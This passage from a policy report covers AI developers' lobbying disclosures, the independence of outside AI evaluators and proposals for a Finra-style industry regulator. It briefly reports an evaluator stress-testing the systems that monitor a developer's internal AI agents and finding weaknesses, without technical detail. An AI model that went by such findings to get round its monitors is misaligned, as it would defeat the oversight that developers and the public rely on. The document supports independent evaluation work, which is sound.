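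The count includes anyone who mentioned AI once among many other subjects, so it measures how widely the issue has spread, not how many people work on it full time. The tax software company Intuit had more AI lobbyists than Google, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was in the top 30. Tanglis and O'Grady acknowledge that the search also missed people who lobbied for data centres but wrote only "energy infrastructure" on the form.

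Spending figures are more informative about individual developers. Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any large technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). Anthropic spent $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, both company records (Infobae, *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington*, 2026). Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter (UA.News, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*, 2026).

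Lobbying spending is growing fastest at the two younger companies. In the first half of the year, Anthropic's nearly tripled to $3.53 million and OpenAI's nearly doubled to $2.22 million, while Google's stayed at its usual level of about $6.5 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

Even these figures are hard to compare, because companies can choose between two accounting methods. OpenAI and Anthropic use the definition in the lobbying law, while the chip maker Nvidia uses one from the tax code. The watchdog group POGO, in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), put the three companies' combined spending for the quarter at about $7.5 million, but their filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to the accounting methods. Requiring a single method would be an easy improvement.

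More seriously, the filings do not show what the companies wanted. Anthropic's third-quarter filing lists the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill to make data-centre companies bear electricity costs that households now pay, but does not show whether Anthropic wanted to pass the bill, weaken it or stop it. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) makes the same point about these filings in general, and adds that spending figures cannot show whether the lobbying worked.

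### What Britain's review found

Britain's Ethics and Integrity Commission reviewed the lobbying rules in July 2026 and called the system "wholly inadequate" (Wingate, *‘Wholly inadequate’ lobbying register must cover foreign firms, watchdog says*). Its chair, Doug Chalmers, wrote that the commission had heard that the register covers only 4–6% of lobbying.

Transparency International UK (2024) compared the register with government departments' published records for 2020 and found that at most 4% of the people and organisations named in those records had registered. Nobody knows what share of all lobbying the register covers, because departments do not publish most calls, messages and meetings with junior officials.

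Britain's lobbying register exempts in-house staff, and consultants are only about a fifth of the country's lobbyists. The government originally argued that the public could already see which companies ministers met, because it published their meetings. Transparency International UK (2025) objects that effective lobbying often starts earlier, with civil servants and members of parliament.

The exemption can also cover well-connected people. The former prime minister David Cameron sought hundreds of millions of pounds of public money for the finance company Greensill Capital, but neither he nor the company had to register. Similarly, George Osborne could lobby a British minister for OpenAI without registering, because he works for the company.

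Consultants with a turnover below £90,000 can also stay off the register because they do not have to register for VAT. Some foreign firms are exempt too. For example, the registrar decided that the lobbying firm Global Counsel MENA did not have to register because it was based outside the UK (Spotlight on Corruption, 2026).

The commission's proposed register of all lobbyists would cover contact with special advisers and more civil servants, not just ministers and permanent secretaries. Departments would also have to publish records of lobbying by WhatsApp and at informal meetings. Expanding the register requires an act of parliament, but departments could publish better records without one.

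The commission also suggested raising the maximum fine from £7,500 to £75,000 per offence. This would be closer to Germany's €50,000 and the US maximum of $200,000, but a large AI developer would barely notice it. The commission's proposal that officials refuse to discuss policy with unregistered organisations would probably matter more. The EU already relies on this approach. It could fail if a government depended so heavily on a developer's models that officials discussed policy with the company anyway.

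### Influence that registers miss

Some of the people with the most influence do not count as lobbyists. In September 2026, leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed at the White House to regulate themselves through internal controls, board oversight and outside audits. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding". A chief executive who negotiates such a deal does not have to be named in the US register unless lobbying takes up a fifth of her work.

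AI developers can also influence policy through seats on advisory councils. In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security appointed Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to a board on the safe use of AI in essential services such as power and transport. Governments have good reasons to ask such people for advice, but members can shape policy before a bill exists and get to know the officials who will write it.

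US law does not treat what members say on a federal advisory committee as lobbying if the committee falls under a separate law that generally requires open meetings and records. This exemption is reasonable for the meetings, but not for private conversations around them. A developer's entry in the lobbying register should list every government advisory seat that its directors or staff hold.

Political spending can be much larger than lobbying budgets. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI regulation (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). That is about seven times what the company spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026. In a New York congressional race, groups affiliated with Anthropic backed Alex Bores, who lost, while Leading the Future, a group linked to OpenAI, campaigned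 against him.

Supporters of Anthropic's spending could argue that it balances money from companies that want less regulation. Critics quoted by Earle suspect that the company wants rules that would hinder its competitors. The public has an interest in knowing about the spending whichever side is right. Super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections, must name their donors, but in election records that are separate from the lobbying register. Nonprofit groups that campaign often do not have to name their donors.

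Developers can also lobby through other organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic belong to the Data Center Coalition, which hired lobbyists to approach the White House in 2025. A developer might pay a think tank for a report against licensing, and the think tank's staff could then present it to legislators as their own work. The report might still be right, but legislators should know who paid for it. The British commission's proposals would help by requiring lobbying organisations to disclose how they are funded.

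The US may find it harder to extend its register to such payments. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), the Supreme Court upheld an earlier lobbying law against a free-speech challenge, but only by interpreting it as limited to direct contact with Congress. A duty to report every payment for policy research would probably face a similar challenge.

Lobbying registers can also leave out former officials who never contact the government themselves. The former minister in the earlier example would not have to register in Britain for coaching an AI developer's staff. In the United States, the company might have to include her fee in its reported lobbying spending, but she would not count as a lobbyist.

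Others work through bodies outside government. Tanglis and O'Grady cite Rich Glick, a former chairman of the US federal energy regulator. His consulting firm represents the Data Center Coalition in discussions at PJM, which runs the wholesale electricity market in all or part of 13 states. Those discussions can affect what data centres pay for power, but they do not appear in federal lobbying reports.

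### Who should record the contact?

A government can require the lobbyist to report a contact, the official to log it, or both. Lobbyists know who is paying them and what the client wants, but a duty on lobbyists covers only people the law defines as lobbyists, and that definition can be hard to apply. Quebec's law has the same kind of "significant part" threshold as Canada's federal law, and its lobbying commissioner found it difficult to tell who had crossed it. The commissioner also pointed out that lobbying may have taken place even when the register has no entry for it (Mondaq's *Reforming Quebec’s Lobbying Regime*).

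Requiring officials to log their meetings avoids the problem of defining a lobbyist, since a minister can log a meeting with anyone, whether a chief executive, a party donor or a former colleague. The logs also show who rarely gets a meeting. Spotlight on Corruption found that 92% of meetings at Britain's business department under the previous government were with companies and 2% with civil society groups. But officials may not know who funded the person they met, and they have their own reasons to keep a log vague. British special advisers currently have to declare only their meetings with media executives.

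It would be best to require both and then compare the records.

| Lobbyist's report | Official's log | What it could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Contact | Readers can compare the two descriptions of the subject |
| Nothing | Contact | The lobbyist was exempt or failed to register |
| Contact | Nothing | The official was exempt or failed to log it |
| Nothing | Nothing | There was no contact, or both sides left it out |

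Only the last case would remain invisible. Making this comparison in Britain now requires searching dozens of websites and hundreds of spreadsheets, and the commission found some records impossible to match. It proposed putting both sets on one digital platform.

Linking the records would also help enforce limits on staff moves. If a former minister had promised not to contact the government on behalf of an AI developer, an overseer could search officials' logs for her name. Adding contracts and political donations would show whether a company that had met a minister later won business from the minister's department. Auditors and journalists could then investigate those contracts, though the sequence alone would not prove that the meeting caused the award.

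Separate offices could keep their own records if every entry carried the same company number, although someone would still need to check any mismatches and have the power to demand an explanation. France's HATVP could do this within one office if it had enough staff.

Each entry about an AI developer should give the date, the people involved, the rule or contract discussed and the change the company wanted. Governments should publish most entries within a month, while the decision is still open.

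The register should make a narrow exception for security warnings. A developer that discovers its model can break into widely used software should tell the government at once, but a duty to publish the details could discourage it from doing so or help attackers. The register could show the meeting's date and participants immediately and withhold the subject until the software is safe. If the developer also used the meeting to ask for a contract or a weaker law, it should have to report that part on the normal schedule.

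## How can outside evaluators and advisers be kept independent?

AI developers generally choose who evaluates them, and some also pay the evaluator or have a say in what it publishes. Since December 2025, evaluators and researchers have written four sets of rules to limit these conflicts of interest. Under all four, an evaluator's pay should not depend on its findings, but only one includes a way to stop developers from choosing their own evaluators. Declarations of interest and cooling-off periods will not remove the main source of bias if developers can still make that choice.

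In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier trials. In March, one person from the nonprofit METR spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face hack. Evaluators who work among a developer's staff can find more than those who test from outside, but they may also grow close to the people they are judging.

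### What could bias an evaluator

The most obvious risk to evaluators' independence is taking fees from the developers they assess. SecureBio, which tests models for biological dangers, asks some companies to cover its costs and takes no money for other assessments. It discloses in each public report whether it received funding. METR has said it takes no payment for its evaluations, though developers have given it free access to models and computing credits.

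An evaluator that refuses fees still depends on the developer, which decides who sees a model before release. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that auditors may expect future work or continued access to depend on favourable findings. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and the companies they assess.

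Jobs and shares can compromise independence as much as fees can. Someone at a private evaluator could receive the same job offer from a developer as the government tester, but public-office rules would not apply to him. Bak-Coleman (2026) imagines a more complicated case in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. An evaluator once co-founded a developer with his sister and gave her his shares when he left. Their father, whose charity funds the evaluator, invested in the developer. Halfway through the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary.

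Real ties are usually looser than that, but there are many. Bak-Coleman's earlier *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) traces connections around the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of 12 organisations. Rajiv Dattani, for example, sits on METR's board and used to advise Transluce, the evaluator that founded the Forum. Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Many of the groups also grew with money from effective altruism, a movement whose donors worry about catastrophic risks from AI.

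None of this shows that anyone softened a finding, and METR published the weaknesses it found at Anthropic. A donor who owns part of a developer is a bigger concern, because a harsh report could cost the donor money. Bak-Coleman complains that the Forum's standard lets donors keep such stakes undisclosed.

An evaluator can also be biased against a developer, for instance if a competitor controls the evaluator. Strong beliefs about AI are harder to deal with. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, worry that evaluators and developers' staff share friends and ideas about which risks matter. They want safeguards against ideological conflicts of interest but concede that nobody yet knows how to measure such conflicts. Demmke and colleagues' warning about public officials also applies here,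 because an overseer who treats every opinion as a conflict of interest will have too much to police. It would be more practical to hire evaluators with different views and let them publish their disagreements.

### Four sets of rules

The Forum published its standard, AEF-1, on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. It sets minimum terms for agreements between evaluators and developers. Brundage and colleagues published a plan for full audits of developers' safety and security in January 2026. Charnock and colleagues proposed terms for embedded evaluators in September, and Kalkar and colleagues described a system of licensed evaluators in November.

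| Issue | AEF-1 | Brundage and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | Kalkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Potential conflicts, including financial dependence | Financial and advisory ties, with public registers | Financial, professional and personal conflicts | Declarations, with periodic checks by an oversight body |
| Pay linked to findings | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned, including extra pay for finding more failures |
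| Shares and jobs | Misses recent jobs and pending offers, according to Bak-Coleman | No direct shares for lead auditors; cooling-off in both directions | Possible cooling-off before joining the developer or a competitor | Recusal if the evaluator or close family holds direct shares |
| Control of the report | Evaluator, with redactions of sensitive material | Auditor decides the conclusions; the company can publish a summary that the auditor confirms is fair | Evaluator, with narrow redactions | Full report to the company and oversight body; formal statement to the public |

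Kalkar and colleagues are right that the ban on linking pay to findings should cover both favorable and unfavorable ones. Evaluators who earned a bonus for each failure they found would have a reason to exaggerate small ones.

The broad agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the same people worked on several of the texts. Four of *Embedded Assessments*' eight authors also contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, as did staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Another contributor, Dean Ball, joined OpenAI six months later. Evaluators know the practical problems best, but they also have an interest in rules they can already meet.

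The AI Evaluator Forum has since asked for more in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 people signed in September 2026. The letter states that developers should not own or govern embedded evaluators or have other significant business with them.

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, seems to fail that test. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic is paying for the evaluation and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. Accenture is so large that it can probably afford to lose the evaluation fees, but a damning report could also hurt the joint business. Anthropic acknowledges that evaluators' funding and reporting standards are unsettled, and it is discussing trials with nonprofits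 that would use their own money.

Smaller evaluators may rely too heavily on one client's fees. In other fields, auditors' independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An evaluator that earned all its fees in equal shares from six AI developers would get about 17% from each, exceeding both limits even if it favoured none of them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold for this reason. Grants and work for other kinds of companies would lower each developer's share.

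### How strict can the rules be when experts are scarce?

Few people are able to test the most advanced models, and many of them have worked for a developer. Charnock and colleagues say that excluding everyone with such a connection would be impractical and undesirable. Brundage and colleagues add that many experts own shares in developers, which they may be unable to sell quickly if the developer is private.

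One proposed compromise would set rules according to a person's role. A lead auditor could not directly own shares in the company under audit, while others on the team could own some if they disclosed them. If a long cooling-off period would rule out too many people, a recent employee of the company could do a narrow technical job as a subcontractor. The audit organisation would have to justify any such exception and disclose it prominently.

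This is reasonable, but a lead auditor could sign off work done by a subcontractor with a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, a requirement that has improved financial audits. But a signature will not help much if the lead auditor cannot judge the technical work. It would be safer to have someone without ties to the developer repeat any test that the main conclusion depends on.

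The shortage should not excuse weak rules indefinitely. Brundage and colleagues propose training academic researchers, many of whom already have the technical skills, to work on audits.

### What AI can borrow from auditors and rating agencies

All three 2026 proposals draw on the rules for financial auditors. After the accounting scandal at Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred US audit firms from selling services such as bookkeeping to the listed companies they audit. The partner who leads an audit must hand over to another partner after five years. Audit firms must also describe in writing any relationship that might reasonably affect their independence, before they accept a client and every year afterwards.

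The limit on other services fits AI well. Kalkar and colleagues propose barring evaluators from selling a developer either advice or help fixing the problems they find. Otherwise an evaluator could come to depend on consulting fees much larger than its testing fees.

The auditors' cooling-off rule is unusual in that it lets people change jobs immediately. Someone who worked on a company's audit can become its chief executive or finance chief right away, but the audit firm then generally cannot audit that company until a year has passed since that person last worked on the audit, so the company has to find another auditor.

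That approach could suit California, which bans most non-compete clauses. An evaluation organisation there might be unable to enforce a promise by its staff to wait a year before joining a developer, but it could more easily agree to stop evaluating any developer that hired its lead tester. A developer could exploit this by hiring the lead tester of an organisation it found too tough. To prevent that, someone other than the developer would have to choose the replacement organisation.

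**Rotation** is harder to apply to AI developers. It limits friendships between evaluators and the staff they assess, but new evaluators have to learn the developer's systems from scratch. METR judged that some of the weaknesses it found at Anthropic would have been "highly non-obvious" without specific technical knowledge of the company's infrastructure. A five-year limit would also be slow for AI, since leading developers release a new model about every two months. For evaluation organisations with too few staff to rotate, Charnock and colleagues suggest that other staff who do not work inside the developer could review the embedded team's findings from time to time.

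**The credit-rating rule** may be the most useful of these models. Rating agencies judge how likely companies are to repay their debts. US rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis apply when an analyst leaves for a company whose debt he or she helped to rate. The agency must review the analyst's ratings from roughly the previous year and revise any that a conflict of interest influenced. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that departing analysts tended to inflate their future employers' ratings before they moved.

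An AI evaluator could likewise review a tester's past work when the tester leaves for a developer. This look-back would not stop anyone from changing jobs, and it would address favours done before leaving, which cooling-off periods miss. Colleagues could repeat many AI tests exactly, while a credit rating is partly a matter of judgement. However, the developer would have to keep the old version of the model available, and the review might come only after millions of people had used it. It would therefore work best alongside a rule that testers stand aside as soon as they begin discussing a job.

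### Who controls what evaluators publish?

An evaluator with no financial ties to a developer is still of little use to the public if the developer can rewrite its report. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September that evaluators could publish key findings without the company's editorial control, and OpenAI soon promised "editorial independence". But in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said both companies were still seeking strict control on 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators might reveal trade secrets or take them to competitors.

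Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions and what they publish. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to approve reports while the two sides got used to working together. But for the public to trust their reports, new evaluators need that control more than established ones do, because they have no record of criticising the company. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports, only to remove confidential information.

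OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, including Apollo Research, which will have a team of six working inside the company for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes Apollo's account of the terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

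The terms are stricter about conversations with staff. Apollo can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This protects OpenAI from rumours but makes it harder to publish concerns supported only by employees' accounts.

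Staff may also be afraid to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two said former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluation agreements preserve whistleblowing rights. Developers should also tell their staff in writing which conversations with evaluators are allowed.

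Charnock and colleagues' plan for detailed public reports at least every quarter is probably the best of the four proposals on publication. Evaluators would control the text and state whether any redaction affected their conclusions. Kalkar and colleagues would give the public only a formal statement of the result, the conditions of the test and its limits, which might not be enough for other experts to check the reasoning.

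Evaluators can also reduce bias by committing to what they will test before they see any results. Kalkar and colleagues would require a plan that lists the questions, methods and evidence needed, with a written reason for every later change. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly proposes testing specific safety claims that the developer has made. An evaluator sympathetic to the developer would find it harder to drop a test that might reflect badly on it once others had seen the list.

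### Paying evaluators from a common fund

Kalkar and colleagues compare the present arrangement to credit ratings before 2008, when banks paid the agencies that rated their securities. A bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. The ratings on many risky mortgage investments turned out to be far too high.

They propose a common fund instead. It would work as follows:

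1. A law would require developers to pay fees into the fund, on a sliding scale.
2. An oversight body would decide which evaluators were qualified for which kinds of work.
3. Qualified evaluators would submit plans for an evaluation, and a separately governed administrator would choose among them. It would compare prices only among plans that were technically good enough.
4. The developer could object if it could document a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but it could not choose the evaluator.
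5. The administrator would pay for completed stages of work, such as gathering the data and delivering the final assessment, whatever the evaluator concluded.

Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests, which could include rechecking a tester's earlier work after they changed jobs. Neither the developer nor the original evaluator could veto these tests.

The best evidence for not letting companies choose and pay their own auditors comes from pollution control. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, ran a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For some factories, the experiment instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool, and had other inspectors repeat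 some of their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the effect was due to the central pool. Measuring smoke is also simpler than judging whether an AI model might deceive its users. Still, the experiment tested real auditors with real clients, so it is stronger evidence than an analogy with banks.

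A fund would require legislation and several new institutions, and collecting bids for each evaluation could take too long when models appear every two months. Evaluators would also depend on the fund's administrator for work, so the administrator would need to be independent too. A simpler first step would be for several developers to pay into a trust that assigned evaluators from an approved list. Meta uses a trust, initially funded with $130 million, to pay for the board that reviews its decisions on users' posts. The trust separates board members' contracts from Meta, but the board still relies on the company to replenish the money.

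Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 on alternatives to developers paying their auditors directly. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire competent, financially independent auditors every year.

### Do researchers disclose their ties?

Most of the proposed safeguards rely on people to declare their own interests, which researchers in a neighbouring field often fail to do. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) used public data to study social media research in leading journals. It found that about half of the papers had ties to industry that could have been disclosed, such as past funding, joint work or employment, but only about one in five of all the papers disclosed any. Roughly three in five papers with ties therefore did not mention them.

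Undisclosed ties were also common among the reviewers and editors who assessed the papers. The study is a good reason to check declarations against public records, as HATVP does with officials' forms. However, a past grant does not prove that a result is wrong, and authors may disagree in good faith about how far back their declarations should go.

AI policy has had similar disputes. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell allege that some researchers took part in debates on AI regulation without disclosing relevant affiliations. An allegation about particular people is weaker evidence than a systematic count, but these debates can shape laws, so people who read them need the same information about affiliations as journal readers do.

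Clear forms would help honest people who do not know what to declare. *Audit Cards* (2025) offers a template for evaluation reports with separate entries for conflicts of interest, pay and how the developer selected the evaluator. A central register would be better still, because readers could see an evaluator's ties across several reports. Having someone other than the evaluator publish these ties might also avoid some of the side effects that Cain and colleagues found when advisers disclosed their own conflicts.

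### Official scientific advisers

Governments can set stricter terms for experts who advise them, because those experts accept a public role. The EU's AI Act created a scientific panel that supports the AI Office and can warn it about dangerous models. Members must be independent of any company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models. Each must make a public declaration of interests, and the AI Office must have procedures to prevent and manage conflicts.

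The United Nations relies more on disclosure. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI with 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. Disclosure may suit a panel that summarises research for every country. The EU panel has a stronger reason to exclude people with ties to a company, because its warnings can lead to action against a particular company.

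A professor with no job or shares at a developer may still have ties to it, such as a laboratory that runs on its free computing credits or several former students on its staff. Declarations for both advisers and evaluators should ask about grants, free access, consulting and recent jobs as well as shares. They should also cover major funders' stakes in developers and close relatives' interests, though the published version can leave out the relatives' names. Anyone who starts talking to a developer about a job should report it that day, because an annual form might not be due until months after the evaluation has ended.

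## Who could enforce these rules on AI developers?

No existing body could enforce all of these rules on AI developers. Governments could give the job to a statutory authority, an industry body supervised by a regulator, or the regulators that already police markets and competition. They could also leave it to committees inside each company. Each option would struggle with at least one of the three cases in the first section, mainly because companies hold some of the facts and governments hold the rest. A shared register would probably work better, with a single body to check it and separate bodies to make decisions.

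### How Finra works

Most proposals for an industry body start from Finra, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokerage firms. It is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry under a government regulator, in this case the SEC.

Finra's power comes from a 1938 law in which Congress allowed brokers to form associations of this kind. Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public must now belong to one, which in practice means Finra, so a firm that Finra expels usually has to close. Finra can also fine firms and bar individuals from the industry. Both can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

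US courts limit how much public power Congress can give a private body, so the SEC has final authority over Finra. It can "abrogate, add to, and delete from" Finra's rules (Thomas, 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*). In 2024 a federal appeals court held that Finra probably cannot expel a firm before the SEC has had a chance to review the decision. A similar body for AI developers would face the same limits.

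Finra is a non-profit funded by its members' fees, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). More than 3,000 firms pay these fees, so Finra could keep operating if it lost almost any one of them. Its board has 10 governors from the industry and 12 public governors, who may not have a material business relationship with a member firm. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, and the board appoints the public governors.

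Finra's long-standing rules on outside activities give the first decision to the employer. A broker must tell her firm in writing before she takes paid work elsewhere. The firm considers whether the work could interfere with her duties or confuse customers, and can forbid it. She must also give notice before most private share deals, such as buying part of a friend's start-up. If she is paid for the deal, she needs the firm's permission, and the firm must supervise the deal as if it were its own. In 2025 Finra proposed merging these rules and dropping most activities unrelated to investment, because firms were spending time on reports of activities such as weekend bar work.

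Finra then checks whether the firm met its obligations. It can demand documents and testimony from firms and brokers, and can bar a broker who refuses. But it cannot subpoena a bank or any other company outside its membership.

Enforcement by a company's own compliance staff would suit AI developers in one respect, since an employer knows which outside interests matter to its business. But the chief executive can dismiss the compliance staff, so her disclosure forms would have to go to the independent directors.

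### The plan for an AI version

In July 2026, while chief executive of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis proposed a body like Finra for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would set the benchmarks for classifying models as "frontier-class" and test those models for dangers such as hacking and help with biological weapons. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Later, models would have to pass the tests to be sold in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if the risks became serious enough.

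Industry would provide most of the money. Hassabis said in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that he wanted a board with an independent majority and hoped the body could start work before the end of the year. He stopped running Google's AI work in August and is now Google DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

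The proposal is about models and has little on the people who make decisions about them. It suggests that developers vet key staff but would not require executives to declare their investments. A body with compulsory membership could add such a rule later.

Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the US administration was considering a similar idea. According to Claims Journal's version of the story, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan, but President Trump had not yet seen it. Officials had not decided how to fund the regulator or what it would test. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that David Sacks, whose waivers are discussed earlier, thought the idea was better than direct government regulation.

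The plan then stalled. A draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. 李, summarizing The Information's reporting in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, blames public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, and adds that the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

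Those three companies plan to launch their own Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, without government oversight. It would write standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. Nobody has said publicly how it would enforce them. A developer could presumably leave whenever a rule became inconvenient, whereas Finra's members cannot leave and stay in business. The first round of assessments is not expected to include Meta.

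The new body could also have its own conflicts of interest. The people under discussion for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who runs the evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who is already a director of OpenAI's nonprofit and an adviser to the US government's testing centre. Some people on the list had not heard from the organisers, so these appointments may not happen. But if Barnes joined, she could help set the terms on which METR and its competitors get certified.

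### Is Finra's record good enough to copy?

Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused Finra of favouring the firms that fund it over small investors. Kahn also cites Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement, who said Finra's fines were so low that some large firms found it cheaper to pay them now and then than to comply. In the first year after Finra gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", it labelled none. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities cases, identified at least 13 firms that it thought qualified.

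Finra's defenders usually argue that the SEC would struggle to do the job alone. The SEC supervises investment advisers directly and examines only a minority of them each year, while Finra bars or suspends hundreds of brokers in a typical year. The missing labels may also have a partly innocent explanation, since a firm can cut staff or contest the decision before Finra applies one. Thomas argues more generally that every kind of regulator risks capture and that a well-designed board can reduce the risk.

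Those replies show that Finra does useful work, but they don't answer Bennett's complaint about fines. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) concludes that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. That seems right for AI, where the risk of capture is higher than in finance. A body with half a dozen members could lose a large part of its income if one of them left.

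Thomas would reduce that risk by charging the companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. He would also give independent governors a majority of two or three seats. But each new independent governor would need the support of most of the industry governors, so that the industry would respect them. Developers could then block any candidate they found too tough, which conflicts with Rauh's advice that the people under scrutiny should not control appointments.

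The main argument for an industry body is that it could hire experts the government can't. Thomas puts the cost of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year, more than Congress will let a civil servant earn. This argument is strong for model testing but weak for conflicts of interest, because finding out whether an executive owns part of a supplier takes accountants and lawyers. France's HATVP does similar work with staff on public salaries.

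### The antitrust obstacle

Competitors who write rules together risk breaking antitrust law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. On 18 September 2026, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in northern California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

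*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the alleged agreement mostly took place on 12 September. That day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly backed him within hours. According to the article, the complaint also cites a July statement in which senior staff at several developers described the pressure not to slow down alone. The plaintiffs do not object if a company decides by itself to slow down.

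Plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, and four public statements on the same day may show only that four executives held similar views. But those who win private antitrust cases can recover three times their losses, so even a doubtful claim can make company lawyers cautious.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said OpenAI need not wait for one. Antitrust officials have mostly been sceptical of exemptions. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The Justice Department's antitrust chief, Stanley Woodward, invited developers to discuss specific concerns. Developers can also ask the department to review a plan and say whether it would challenge it. According to Mills (2026),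 in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, a bill from Senators Banks and Schiff would exempt the sharing of threat information. Conflict-of-interest rules would need separate antitrust protection.

How much protection from antitrust law AI developers need when they adopt a rule together depends on the rule. A shared requirement for executives to declare their investments carries little risk because each company can still set its own prices, products and release dates. Joint limits on hiring are much riskier. In 2010, the US Justice Department sued Apple and Google, among others, over agreements not to cold-call each other's employees. If developers kept a joint list of approved evaluators, an evaluator left off it could sue.

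Government supervision makes such rules safer from antitrust challenges. In 2007 the Supreme Court rejected an antitrust case about share offerings because the SEC already supervised the conduct and antitrust law would have clashed with securities law. The developers' planned standards authority would lack that protection. Thomas suggests that, until Congress acts, the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which can shield participants from antitrust liability.

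### A new authority, existing regulators or the board

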